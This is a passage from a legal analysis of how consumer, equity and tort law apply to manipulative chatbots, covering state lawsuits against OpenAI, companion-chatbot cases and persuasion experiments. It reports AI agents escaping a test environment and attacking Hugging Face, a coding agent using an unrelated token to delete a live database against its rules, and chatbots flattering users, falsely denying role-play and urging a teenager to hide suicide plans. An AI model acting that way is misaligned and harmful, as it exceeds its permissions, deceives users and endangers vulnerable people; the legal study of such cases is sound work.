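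*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes California's suit, filed on 16 November, as a case about AI models going rogue. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested such models under strict control. The state's claims of unfair competition and public nuisance do not depend on how ChatGPT talks to its users.

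Florida's complaint is the most useful for the law of manipulation because it applies several standards to the same chatbot. Six of its ten counts allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. The other four rely on the consumer statute.

| What Florida alleges | Standard | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, reliable and properly tested | Deception | Likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment |
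| ChatGPT presents itself as having human emotions | Deception, unfairness and unconscionability | The tests in the other rows |
| Its design promotes compulsive and prolonged use | Unfairness and unconscionability | For unfairness, both the older Florida test and the federal injury test |
| Users must take OpenAI's terms or leave them | Unconscionability | No meaningful choice, and terms that unreasonably favour the company |
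| OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without their parents' consent | Unfairness | Breach of the federal children's privacy rules |

### What OpenAI said about safety

Most of the states' claims concern OpenAI's own statements. Florida cites OpenAI's statement on social media that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and its description of safety as core to its mission. Arkansas also accuses the company of hiding safety risks. The state is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause on the testing of advanced models (Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Iowa alleges that OpenAI did not give proper warnings or restrict how minors use the chatbot (Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

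To show that the statements were false, Florida points to OpenAI's release of the model GPT-4o in 2024. It alleges that the company moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day, cut safety testing from months to one week, and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Florida also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the dangers of future AI, but gave it 1% or 2%.

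These allegations vary in strength. Calling safety core to a mission is close to puffery. A claim that teenagers are safe by default is more specific, and it matters to parents. The broken promise about computing power is easy to verify but may not be material, because few people choose a chatbot for homework or recipes based on how much computing power its maker devotes to long-term research.

A court could decide all of these claims without ruling on how a chatbot may talk to people. If the states won only on them, OpenAI could comply by testing more or advertising less. A sycophantic chatbot with an accurate warning label would satisfy the law of deception, but it could still encourage a user to stop taking prescribed medication.

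### What ChatGPT said to its users

The states' other main accusation is about how the chatbots talk to users. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users, imitate empathy and suggest further topics, because longer conversations produce more training data and more paid subscriptions. Iowa alleges that the chatbot feigns compassion while preying on vulnerable people. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the states made very similar claims about social media companies.

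Florida's best example is Allan Brooks, who never finished high school. He began discussing mathematics with ChatGPT, which told him he was close to discoveries about time travel and the nature of the universe. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it said no. It also told him he would need a paid subscription to work out his theory fully, and he bought one immediately. Weeks later he learned that the discoveries were imaginary. A former OpenAI safety researcher who read the logs found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

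If these facts are right, Brooks has a stronger case than the invented user whose assistant endorses a plan to stop taking medication, because the chatbot started much of the trouble and he paid money as a result. Florida argues that users could not reasonably avoid such harm because OpenAI did not warn them. A better argument for Brooks is that he did what a careful person would do by asking ChatGPT, and its answer was false. A general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes might not have outweighed that reassurance.

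Other allegations concern isolation. According to Levy, Arizona claims that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. Florida repeats an allegation from a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, the chatbot asked him to keep it out of sight. Keeping a vulnerable person away from outside help is a classic tactic in undue influence cases, and it is easier to identify in a transcript than excessive warmth.

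The complaint's evidence about users in general is weaker. Florida cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This could reflect sycophancy, but people also ask many questions whose right answer is yes. Florida also cites an MIT study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, but that may be partly because lonely people use it more.

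Florida also treats first-person pronouns and emotive language as false claims to be human. This goes too far, because nobody is misled when a chatbot says "I found three hotels". The argument is much stronger against a companion chatbot that insists it loves the user.

Florida's unconscionability count relies on the test from *Williams v. Walker-Thomas*. Florida can point to terms that users cannot negotiate, but it cites misleading safety claims and missing safeguards as evidence that the terms are harsh, and these are not terms. The statute bans unconscionable "acts or practices", so Florida might do better to argue that the statute, like Australian law, covers exploitative conduct even where the contract is ordinary.

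Much of Florida's evidence comes from journalism, academic studies and other people's lawsuits. The FTC had a stronger case against Amazon because it had the company's own messages and experiments. OpenAI has publicly admitted that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", though it presented this as a fault to correct. The states would have to obtain records showing what the company had measured beforehand and whether anyone defended the agreeable version because it kept people talking.

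### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them. Levy reports that, according to the company, ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need a parent's permission. The company says the version for teenagers has safeguards against content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. OpenAI also wants rules that apply to the whole industry.

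The usage figures are a fair response to any suggestion that ChatGPT harms most teenagers, but they are little help in assessing harm to the few who may spend hours a day confiding in it. The most serious allegations are about people like them. Florida also disputes how well the protections work. It alleges that the free version does not check users' ages, and that parents receive alerts only in limited situations and only if they have linked their account to their child's.

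OpenAI's point about the industry is reasonable, because a settlement could put the company at a disadvantage against a rival whose chatbot flatters people more. That is a reason to sue the rival too, or to legislate, but it is not a defence to a claim that OpenAI misled its own customers.

### Garcia and the companion cases

The best-known case about a companion chatbot began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14 after months of intimate conversations with a character based on one from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the company had designed the app to make children dependent on it, and that the character had urged Sewell to "come home" to it shortly before his death. She also sued Google, which had close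 ties to the company and its founders.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including a claim under the same Florida consumer statute that the state now relies on against OpenAI. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. In the product liability claims, she treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, but not where she complained about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is useful but difficult to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a character's plea to a lonely boy is both an expression and the result of how the company trained and configured the system.

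In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms, so she never had to prove her allegations. In one of the other cases, two Texas families alleged that when a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents. In late 2025, before the settlement, Character Technologies had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

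In the same month, Kentucky sued Character Technologies under the state's consumer protection statute, alleging that the company had presented a dangerous app as harmless entertainment and exposed children to conversations that encouraged self-harm. Like the OpenAI cases, the suit concerns both the advertising and the conversations.

### The free-speech defence

Chatbot companies can argue that these lawsuits punish speech protected by the First Amendment. Their best precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. The court held that games communicate ideas as books and films do, even though the player takes part in the story. It also found that California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. A companion company could describe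 its product as interactive fiction and argue that studies linking chatbots to loneliness also show at most a correlation.

The companies can also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts according to its own standards. A developer that chooses its chatbot's tone and values is arguably doing something similar. But the majority did not decide whether this reasoning covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Barrett asked whether a human makes any expressive choice when an AI system determines what to remove. If a companion chatbot learned to plead with users only because pleading kept them online, the company would struggle to present the plea as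 its own message.

Character Technologies raised this defence against Garcia. Judge Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the characters' output was speech. She thought the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Other courts do not have to follow her, and her position may be hard to maintain because people read chatbots' answers for information and ideas. A state that banned all chatbots from discussing abortion would surely be interfering with what its citizens may read.

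A more durable reply is that consumer law regulates commercial conduct, even when the conduct consists of words. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising and so gives OpenAI little help against claims that it lied about safety testing. It also does not normally prevent a court from cancelling a sale because of what the salesman said. On this reasoning, a state could forbid a companion chatbot from begging a user to stay when she tries to cancel her subscription, because the plea is part of a commercial transaction.

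The reply is weaker when nothing is for sale at that moment. A judge who held a company liable because its chatbot was too agreeable about politics or religion would be judging the content of a conversation. The states would be safer challenging specific practices that they can show led to injury, such as telling a child to keep secrets from his parents or falsely denying that a conversation is role-play.

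Florida has asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). A complete ban for minors would be difficult to reconcile with *Brown*, because it would also block uses such as getting help with algebra. A narrower order to stop the chatbot from discouraging minors from talking to their parents would raise a much smaller problem.

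### Decisions, settlements and allegations

No court appears to have found after a trial that a chatbot's conversation was deceptive, unfair or unconscionable. The judge in *Garcia* had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and decided only that most of her claims could proceed. The Florida court does not appear to have ruled on the state's request for restrictions, and the October and November suits are too recent to have gone far. Private cases may produce the first verdict. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, has helped bring roughly sixteen such cases against OpenAI in California, and Bernard and Hendrix report that many of them are now in a single coordinated proceeding.

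No lawsuit appears to have pleaded that a chatbot exercised undue influence over its user. None of Florida's ten counts does, although the state's lawyers allege that ChatGPT uses false friendship to gain people's trust and sell them subscriptions. This is probably partly because the doctrine only undoes transactions, while attorneys general want penalties and changes to the product, and bereaved families want compensation.

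Brooks's subscription would be a plausible test of the doctrine. He trusted ChatGPT, it had reinforced his delusion, and he paid for the upgrade because it told him to. But if he won, he would recover only his subscription payments, which would hardly cover an hour of a lawyer's time. A claim over a $6,000 lifetime plan would be more worth bringing.

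## Whose intention counts when a model has learned the tactic

OpenAI may not have wanted ChatGPT to flatter Allan Brooks. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If people slightly prefer to hear that they are right, many thousands of these comparisons can produce an assistant that agrees with almost anything, although nobody told it to. Similarly, a developer that trains a companion to keep conversations going could end up with one that pleads with users to stay.

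This makes it harder to apply any legal test that depends on finding a person who set out to exploit the victim. Suppose an assistant keeps endorsing a user's plan to cut off his family and stop taking prescribed medication. The user can print out the answers that harmed him, but he may not find anyone who intended them or even knew about them.

### What each test requires

| Test | State of mind the claimant or authority must prove | Could it cover a habit nobody planned? |
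|---|---|---|
| Actual undue influence | No intention to harm, but there must be improper pressure or abuse of trust | Possibly, if a court treats the model's pressure as the company's |
| Presumed undue influence | None | Yes, if there is a transaction to undo |
| Unconscionability in equity | Knowledge of a special disadvantage, and exploitation of it | Probably not until the company learns of the problem |
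| Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law | No intention, though knowledge of the risk is important evidence | Yes, especially if the company foresaw the risk |
| Deception under Section 5 | None | Yes, if users are likely to be misled on a material point |
| Unfairness under Section 5 | None | Yes, if the injury is serious enough and users cannot reasonably avoid it |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No intention to harm, but arguably a purpose to manipulate | Disputed, because of the word "purposefully" |
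| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No intention to harm, but the system must exploit a vulnerability | Arguably |

Most of these tests can apply to a tactic the model learned without anyone planning it. Intention matters most in equitable unconscionability, in the argument over Article 5(1)(a), and in decisions about punishment. The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy would also make purpose relevant again in the law of deception, because it treats technical errors more leniently than deliberate steering.

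The user who wants to stop his medication may not meet the tests that don't depend on intention, because they have other requirements, such as a contract that a court could undo. Evidence that the company knew what its assistant was doing would strengthen almost any claim, so it matters whose knowledge a court will count.

### The programmer's knowledge

The best-known decision on this question is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 used fully automated software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. As Cheong and Zou recount, Quoine failed to update some critical systems in 2017, so the program that placed Quoine's own orders could no longer get prices from outside markets. Few orders remained on the exchange. In 13 trades, B2C2's software sold cryptocurrency to two other users at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and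 B2C2 sued.

A court can sometimes cancel a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew it. Quoine argued that the buyers had made such a mistake, since nobody would knowingly pay 250 times the market price. But no human at B2C2 had agreed to the trades as they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The trial judge looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the relevant part of the program, in a passage quoted in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* On appeal, four of the five judges also looked at the programmer's state of mind, but considered it up to the moment of the contract. According to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), they asked whether the programmer knew that only a mistaken person would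 ever accept the offer, and was trying to take advantage of that. The rule also covers a programmer or user of the software who finds out later that someone may be mistaken and lets the program keep running to exploit it. The majority found no evidence of either, so the trades stood.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood in the circumstances. He thought any such trader would have realised at once that a computer system had broken down. He also thought it wrong to ignore normally crucial facts just because both sides had used machines with no consciousness or intentions.

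The majority limited its rule to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Someone who writes such a program decides what it will do, so it makes sense to ask what that person was thinking. That question makes much less sense for the assistant that endorses the user's plan. Its engineers wrote the training code but did not write its replies, and the people who rated its answers knew nothing about how it would treat this user. It may also give him a different answer if he asks again. The majority accepted that new technology might eventually require legislation.

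The part of the rule about letting a program run is more useful. If the engineers learn in March that the assistant endorses dangerous medical plans and leave it unchanged, they have relevant knowledge about every conversation from then on. But knowledge in a large company is often scattered. One team may have seen the test results, another may have chosen the training method, and a third may be the only one that knows many users are ill.

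Mance's approach avoids this difficulty, because a court could ask what an honest and reasonable adviser would have realised from the conversation. An adviser who read that a patient was about to stop an important drug would realise that the patient needed to talk to his doctor. But the price in Mance's case, 250 times the market rate, was an unusually clear sign that something had gone wrong. A reasonable adviser would find it harder to tell whether the same patient should stop seeing his family.

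### Intention in the company's systems

Under Elise Bant's theory of systems intentionality, a court can infer what a company intended from how it set up and ran its business. The court does not have to find one employee with a guilty mind, so the theory applies even when knowledge is scattered across the company. Justices Gordon and Edelman used the theory against the college that removed its enrolment safeguards.

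Two days after the judgment, Bant (2024) suggested in an email to other scholars, *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, that the two judges had expressed their reasoning broadly enough to apply across civil and criminal law. That may prove right, but the other judges dismissed the college's appeal without adopting the theory. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot thought the college's argument about intention rested on an incomplete account of the facts.

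For an AI company, the system would include how it trains, tests and releases its models. Suppose version A of its assistant endorses dangerous medical plans in 4% of test conversations and version B in 11%, but more people return to version B the following week. The company has a standing policy of releasing whichever version keeps more users, so it releases B. Perhaps no employee looked at both sets of figures. Bant's theory would still let a court treat the policy as evidence of what the company wanted, because the company had arranged its business so that user retention always decided which version it released.

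Courts might find intention too easily. Large products have harmful side effects that persist because they are expensive to fix, and a carmaker can predict crashes without intending them. Training also changes thousands of a model's behaviours at once, so people may have preferred one version to another because it was better at cooking or spreadsheets, rather than because it used the tactic.

The inference is strongest when the company profits from the harm itself. The college's extra revenue came largely from students who should never have enrolled. To make the same argument about the assistant, the user would need evidence that people came back because it agreed with them. The company could test this by making the model agree less while changing as little else as possible. If fewer people came back and the company then reversed the change, it would be hard to call the result an accident.

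### Objective standards

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". Marks summarises their proposal as using objective legal standards in place of a mental state, so courts would not need to look for an intention. Courts already treat careless driving this way. If a driver hits a cyclist, the court asks whether a reasonable driver would have stopped in time, and good intentions are no defence.

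The user could argue that a reasonable company would have checked whether its training rewarded the assistant for agreeing with users when doing so was dangerous, and would have made the assistant suggest seeing a doctor before discussing how to stop a drug. He would not need to show that anyone wanted him to stop taking the drug.

Ayres and Balkin would apply fiduciary standards to an AI system that does the work of a fiduciary. Marks objects that this assumes we already know when a system takes on that role. Ordinary negligence law has a similar gap, since courts have had few chances to decide what reasonable care requires of a chatbot. An assistant that refused to discuss medication at all would be safer in this case, but useless to a patient who wanted to understand a side effect before an appointment. Courts could fill the gap gradually, as they did for drivers and doctors, but early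 defendants would have little guidance.

An objective standard also treats a company that made an honest mistake much like one that knew about the problem and profited from it. This is reasonable if the user only wants compensation, because he is equally ill in both cases. But it would be unfair as the only basis for a large fine, and it would not reflect why deliberate exploitation is worse.

### The model as a tool

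Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, takes a simpler view and regards AI systems as tools. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him how existing law applied to an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. He replied that he would resist the urge to "anthropomorphize" such systems. He said that when AI companies announced that an agent had escaped their control, the audit trails later showed that someone had instructed it. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, quotes him as saying that the man who wielded the hammer "ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct".

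Ferguson's main concern, Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*, is that companies will blame their software to escape liability. Writing about contracts, Paterson and Bant similarly warn that businesses may avoid responsibility for unexpected results if courts treat algorithms as agents. Five days after the speech, a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

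But Ferguson's reasoning assumes somebody told the tool what to do. Nobody told the assistant to endorse the user's plan, and an audit trail might contain only an instruction to be helpful. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident that shows the same weakness. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. This took about nine seconds and broke the explicit safety rules PocketOS had given it.

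Brinsa answers that people had still given the agent its power, because it could access the token and the cloud platform did not require confirmation. The tool theory works better if it covers everything a company controls, not only the instructions it gives. The company behind the assistant chose to train it on ratings and chose how much to test it. But companies have some control over nearly everything their products do, so a court would still need to decide which of those choices were wrong. It would probably ask what a reasonable company would have done.

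Ferguson's record also suggests that he would still consider a provider's knowledge. In his dissent in the Rytr case, he argued that the provider of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. Brinsa adds that no rule, statute or court decision backs the Austin remarks.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, agrees that companies should answer for their agents, but has pointed out that some statutes do not let courts reach that result. On 30 September 2026, he testified to a Senate subcommittee that reports on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, does not allow that substitution. *The legal questions raised by agentic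 AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no human at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not pursue a charge under the statute as it stands.

This is a smaller obstacle for manipulation than for hacking, because most of the law on manipulation is civil. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm himself thinks negligence, product liability and unfair practices law may already apply to AI agents. He also wants strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for the gravest harms. As *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) describes it, strict liability would cover only serious injuries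 and deaths connected with cyber incidents, so it would not help the user with the medication.

### When one company trains the model and another deploys it

Suppose the assistant is part of a wellness app. The wellness company licensed the model from the developer that trained it, gave it a friendly name and told it to be "warm and supportive". The developer may know from its tests that the model agrees too much, but it has never seen the app's users. The wellness company knows that many of its users have psychiatric conditions, but it doesn't know how the developer trained the model. If a court needs one defendant who understood both the model's tendency to agree and the users' conditions, it may not find one.

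Marks would impose fiduciary duties on the company that deploys the system, because the company placed it in front of a vulnerable person. The duties would cover only what the system took on, but a chatbot could create a duty by what it says. If the assistant told the user that it would look after his treatment, the wellness company might owe him a duty that isn't in its advertising.

Two responses to *Quoine* also favour looking at the company that uses the software. Harsimar Dhanoa compares the programmer to a lawyer acting for a client, and thinks courts should focus on what the client knew, particularly if the client chose a widely available tool. Vincent Ooi would generally make whoever deploys an algorithm bear the risk that it fails.

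The wellness company, however, cannot retrain the model and may never have seen the test results. Ohm would therefore make both developers and deployers liable, at least for cyberattacks. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that takes the same approach to hacking by AI agents, with both civil and criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

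The user should be able to sue the wellness company first, since he dealt with it and can't be expected to know whose model it uses. The two companies should then divide the loss according to what the developer disclosed. If the developer warned customers that the model tended to endorse patients' plans to stop medication, and the wellness company used it anyway, the wellness company should bear most of the loss. If the developer kept the test results to itself, it should bear most of the loss, and the user should also be able to sue it directly. The instruction to be supportive complicates this because it may have made a mild tendency dangerous, so someone would have to test the model with and without that instruction.

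### Keeping a tactic after the tests reveal it

A criterion for a model's behaviour does not need to mention intention. A reviewer can check whether an assistant's medical answers change with what the user wants to hear, and whether following them could seriously hurt the user. If both are true, the company should fix the assistant regardless of how the behaviour arose. The same facts can be reasonable grounds for a refund or a court order to change the product.

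To win civil penalties in court for a breach of one of its rules, however, the FTC must show that the company knew it was breaking the rule, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew.

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it had not known this was possible. A company's own tests can also supply that knowledge. If they find the harmful agreement in March, and the company still hasn't fixed it in September because doing so would lower the ratings, it can hardly call the behavior an accident of training. The *Quoine* majority would ask why the company let the program run. Justices Gordon and Edelman could infer that the company wanted the result, and even on Ferguson's view in *Rytr* it had reason to know.

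Kajunju's argument is too strong if it makes a company guilty of every later instance of any known fault. Developers know about thousands of rare faults in their models and cannot remove them all at once. A court should consider how serious the fault was, how long the company had known about it, how hard it was to fix, and what the company did in the meantime. A developer that immediately stopped its assistant from advising on prescription drugs and spent six months retraining it should not face the same penalty as one that did nothing.

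Penalties that depend on what a company knew also give companies a reason not to test. Courts can reduce this incentive by asking what the company should have known, as Florida's statute does. Harmful agreement is now such a familiar problem that a developer could hardly claim to be surprised by it. But test results will always be better evidence than an argument about what tests would have shown, so a regulator should reduce the penalty for a company that tested early and acted on the results.

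Individual managers may be liable too. In the college's case, an appeal court had held Blake Wills responsible only from 20 November 2015, when he became acting chief executive. The High Court of Australia held him responsible from 7 September, the day the college removed its safeguards, because he already knew the essential facts as the parent company's chief operating officer. On that reasoning, an Australian product manager who read the March test results and helped to keep the assistant unchanged could be personally liable, even if they had never run the company.

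## Proving harm when effects are small, personal or spread over millions

A company may know which tactic its chatbot has learned and still win in court, because the other side usually has to show that the tactic affected someone. Chatbots make such an effect hard to prove in three ways. Courts ask what caused one person's decision, but a small influence often shows up only when someone compares thousands of users. Many legal tests ask how a reasonable or average person would respond to a message, but a chatbot writes a different message for each user. And some users end up with a changed opinion, a stronger attachment or less independence without having bought anything.

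### One buyer in twenty-one

Suppose 20 in 100 users buy a $60 product when an assistant describes it neutrally, and 21 in 100 buy it when the assistant uses a manipulative pitch. If the company uses the pitch on 10 million people, 2.1 million of them buy instead of 2 million, so the pitch causes 100,000 extra purchases, worth $6 million.

One of the 2.1 million buyers sues. In most civil cases, she must show that the pitch more likely than not caused her to buy. If the pitch deterred nobody, 20 of every 21 buyers would have bought anyway, so the chance that it caused her purchase is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. She loses, and so does every other buyer who brings the same claim, even though the pitch caused 100,000 of the purchases.

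The 5% is only a minimum, because a pitch can repel some people while it attracts others. Suppose that in every 100 users it wins over 11 who would not have bought and drives away 10 who would have. Sales still rise from 20 to 21, but 11 of the 21 buyers, or 52%, now bought because of the pitch. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, explain that no experiment can fully distinguish these two situations, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the influence. An experiment can only set limits. The lower limit is:

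1 − (share who buy without the influence ÷ share who buy with it)

The upper limit in this example is 100%, so a court can't conclude that the pitch probably didn't sway the buyer. But she has the burden of proof, so she loses if the question stays open.

The formula underlies a common rule of thumb that if an influence more than doubles the rate of an outcome, it probably caused the outcome in any given case. This rule can be too generous as well as too strict. If the pitch raised purchases from 20 to 45 in 100, all 45 buyers could win, including as many as 20 who would have bought anyway.

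The buyer would have a stronger case with figures for people like her. Suppose one user in ten is very isolated, and the pitch raises purchases in that group from 8 in 100 to 18 in 100 but has no effect on anyone else. The overall rise is still one percentage point, but there is now at least a 56% chance that the pitch caused any particular isolated buyer's purchase. The company could make this comparison from its own records, but the buyer could not.

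### Counting tactics and counting effects

Transcripts are much easier to get than figures like these, so it would help claimants if heavy use of manipulative tactics showed that the tactics had worked. Akbulut and colleagues tested this in nine studies in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. For some participants, the researchers also told the model to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

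In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. But the instruction made no significant difference to how often people changed their views, signed a petition or donated money. In the finance and health studies, it did increase some changes in belief. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion, and attacks on other groups with more. The model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

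Such transcripts may be enough for a regulator under laws that forbid a practice because of its likely effect, but a claimant would also need evidence that the tactics worked. A company also could not clear itself by showing that its chatbot rarely used those tactics.

The formula can be applied to the counts from the finance study. Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the recommended fund, 49% moved further towards it after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 17% of those who read the cards. This gives at least a 66% chance that the conversation, and not just the information on the cards, produced any one of these changes. But when participants could stake a small bonus on their investment strategy, 62% did so after the conversation and 52% after the cards, which gives a minimum of only 16%. Causation would therefore meet the civil standard of proof for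 the change in belief but might not for the decision to stake money. Even the 66% figure does not establish manipulation, because some people may have changed their minds for good reasons.

### Hidden and open persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the common assumption that hidden influence is more dangerous than open influence, over a longer period than most experiments cover. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

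The eight hidden weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The hidden version failed mostly because it had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered its arguments. The rest usually saw a sentence or two in a discussion of something else. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was less willing to keep using it.

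No court could find from these results that the chatbot had changed a particular person's vote. A regulator who had to prove injury would struggle too, although one relying on the law of deception could point to the secret instruction itself. The results also give regulators reason not to apply a figure from a paid conversation about one topic to everyday use.

Hidden influence works much better when the user has asked for a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored. Of those using a search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% of those using a chatbot told to promote them. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide the promotion,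 the figure fell to 41%, but few people could identify which books it had promoted.

| Outcome | Without the influence | With it | Minimum chance that it moved a given person who did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought after the invented pitch | 20% | 21% | 5% |
| Staked a bonus on an investment strategy (Akbulut and colleagues) | 52% | 62% | 16% |
| Chose a sponsored book, hidden promotion (Salvi and colleagues) | 22% | 41% | 45% |
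| Chose a sponsored book, promotion not deliberately hidden (Salvi and colleagues) | 22% | 61% | 63% |
| Moved further towards the recommended fund (Akbulut and colleagues) | 17% | 49% | 66% |

The 45% minimum depends on what the court thinks would have happened otherwise. It comes from comparing the chatbot with the search page, which also slightly favoured sponsored books. If the court instead compared the chatbot with a random choice, which would land on a sponsored book 20% of the time, the minimum would be 51% and the reader would narrowly win.

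Hiding the persuasion weakened it in both experiments, but it was still strong enough to matter when people were already shopping. The secret commission on the $240 hotel is much closer to the book experiment than to the political one. Hidden influence also has an advantage that these figures don't measure, since people who never notice it can't complain or sue.

Open influence needs more attention than the law of deception gives it. In the book experiment, a warning and clear "Sponsored" labels reduced the chatbot's success rate only from 61% to about 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that adds the word "Sponsored" may therefore comply with the law and lose very few sales. The running labels that Smith and colleagues tested worked much better.

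Open persuasion by AI can also be stronger than the persuasion courts are used to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, elite debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On political questions, AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p, compared with a conversation about something else.

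In *Odorizzi*, the California court assumed that an adult can cope with a saleswoman who uses all her wiles. A judge could infer from these experiments that AI sales talk puts more pressure on a customer than that assumption allows. But the AI beat the debaters mainly by making more factual claims, and its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages. Giving someone many reasons is persuasion, however well it works, unless the reasons are false. People in the study could hardly tell which claims were false, so a regulator would do better to check the chatbot's claims than to ask its users whether it had misled them.

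AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. An investigator who surveyed customers a year after a sale might find little trace of the persuasion, even though the customers had already paid.

### A message written for one person

Suppose an AI companion tells a recently widowed man of 45, "Your wife would hate to see you sitting here alone", and then offers him the $6,000 lifetime plan. The average consumer, the usual standard in European law, is not widowed and would find the message strange. Both American and European law let courts consider the average member of a group that a company targets, but the company may have sent this message only to him.

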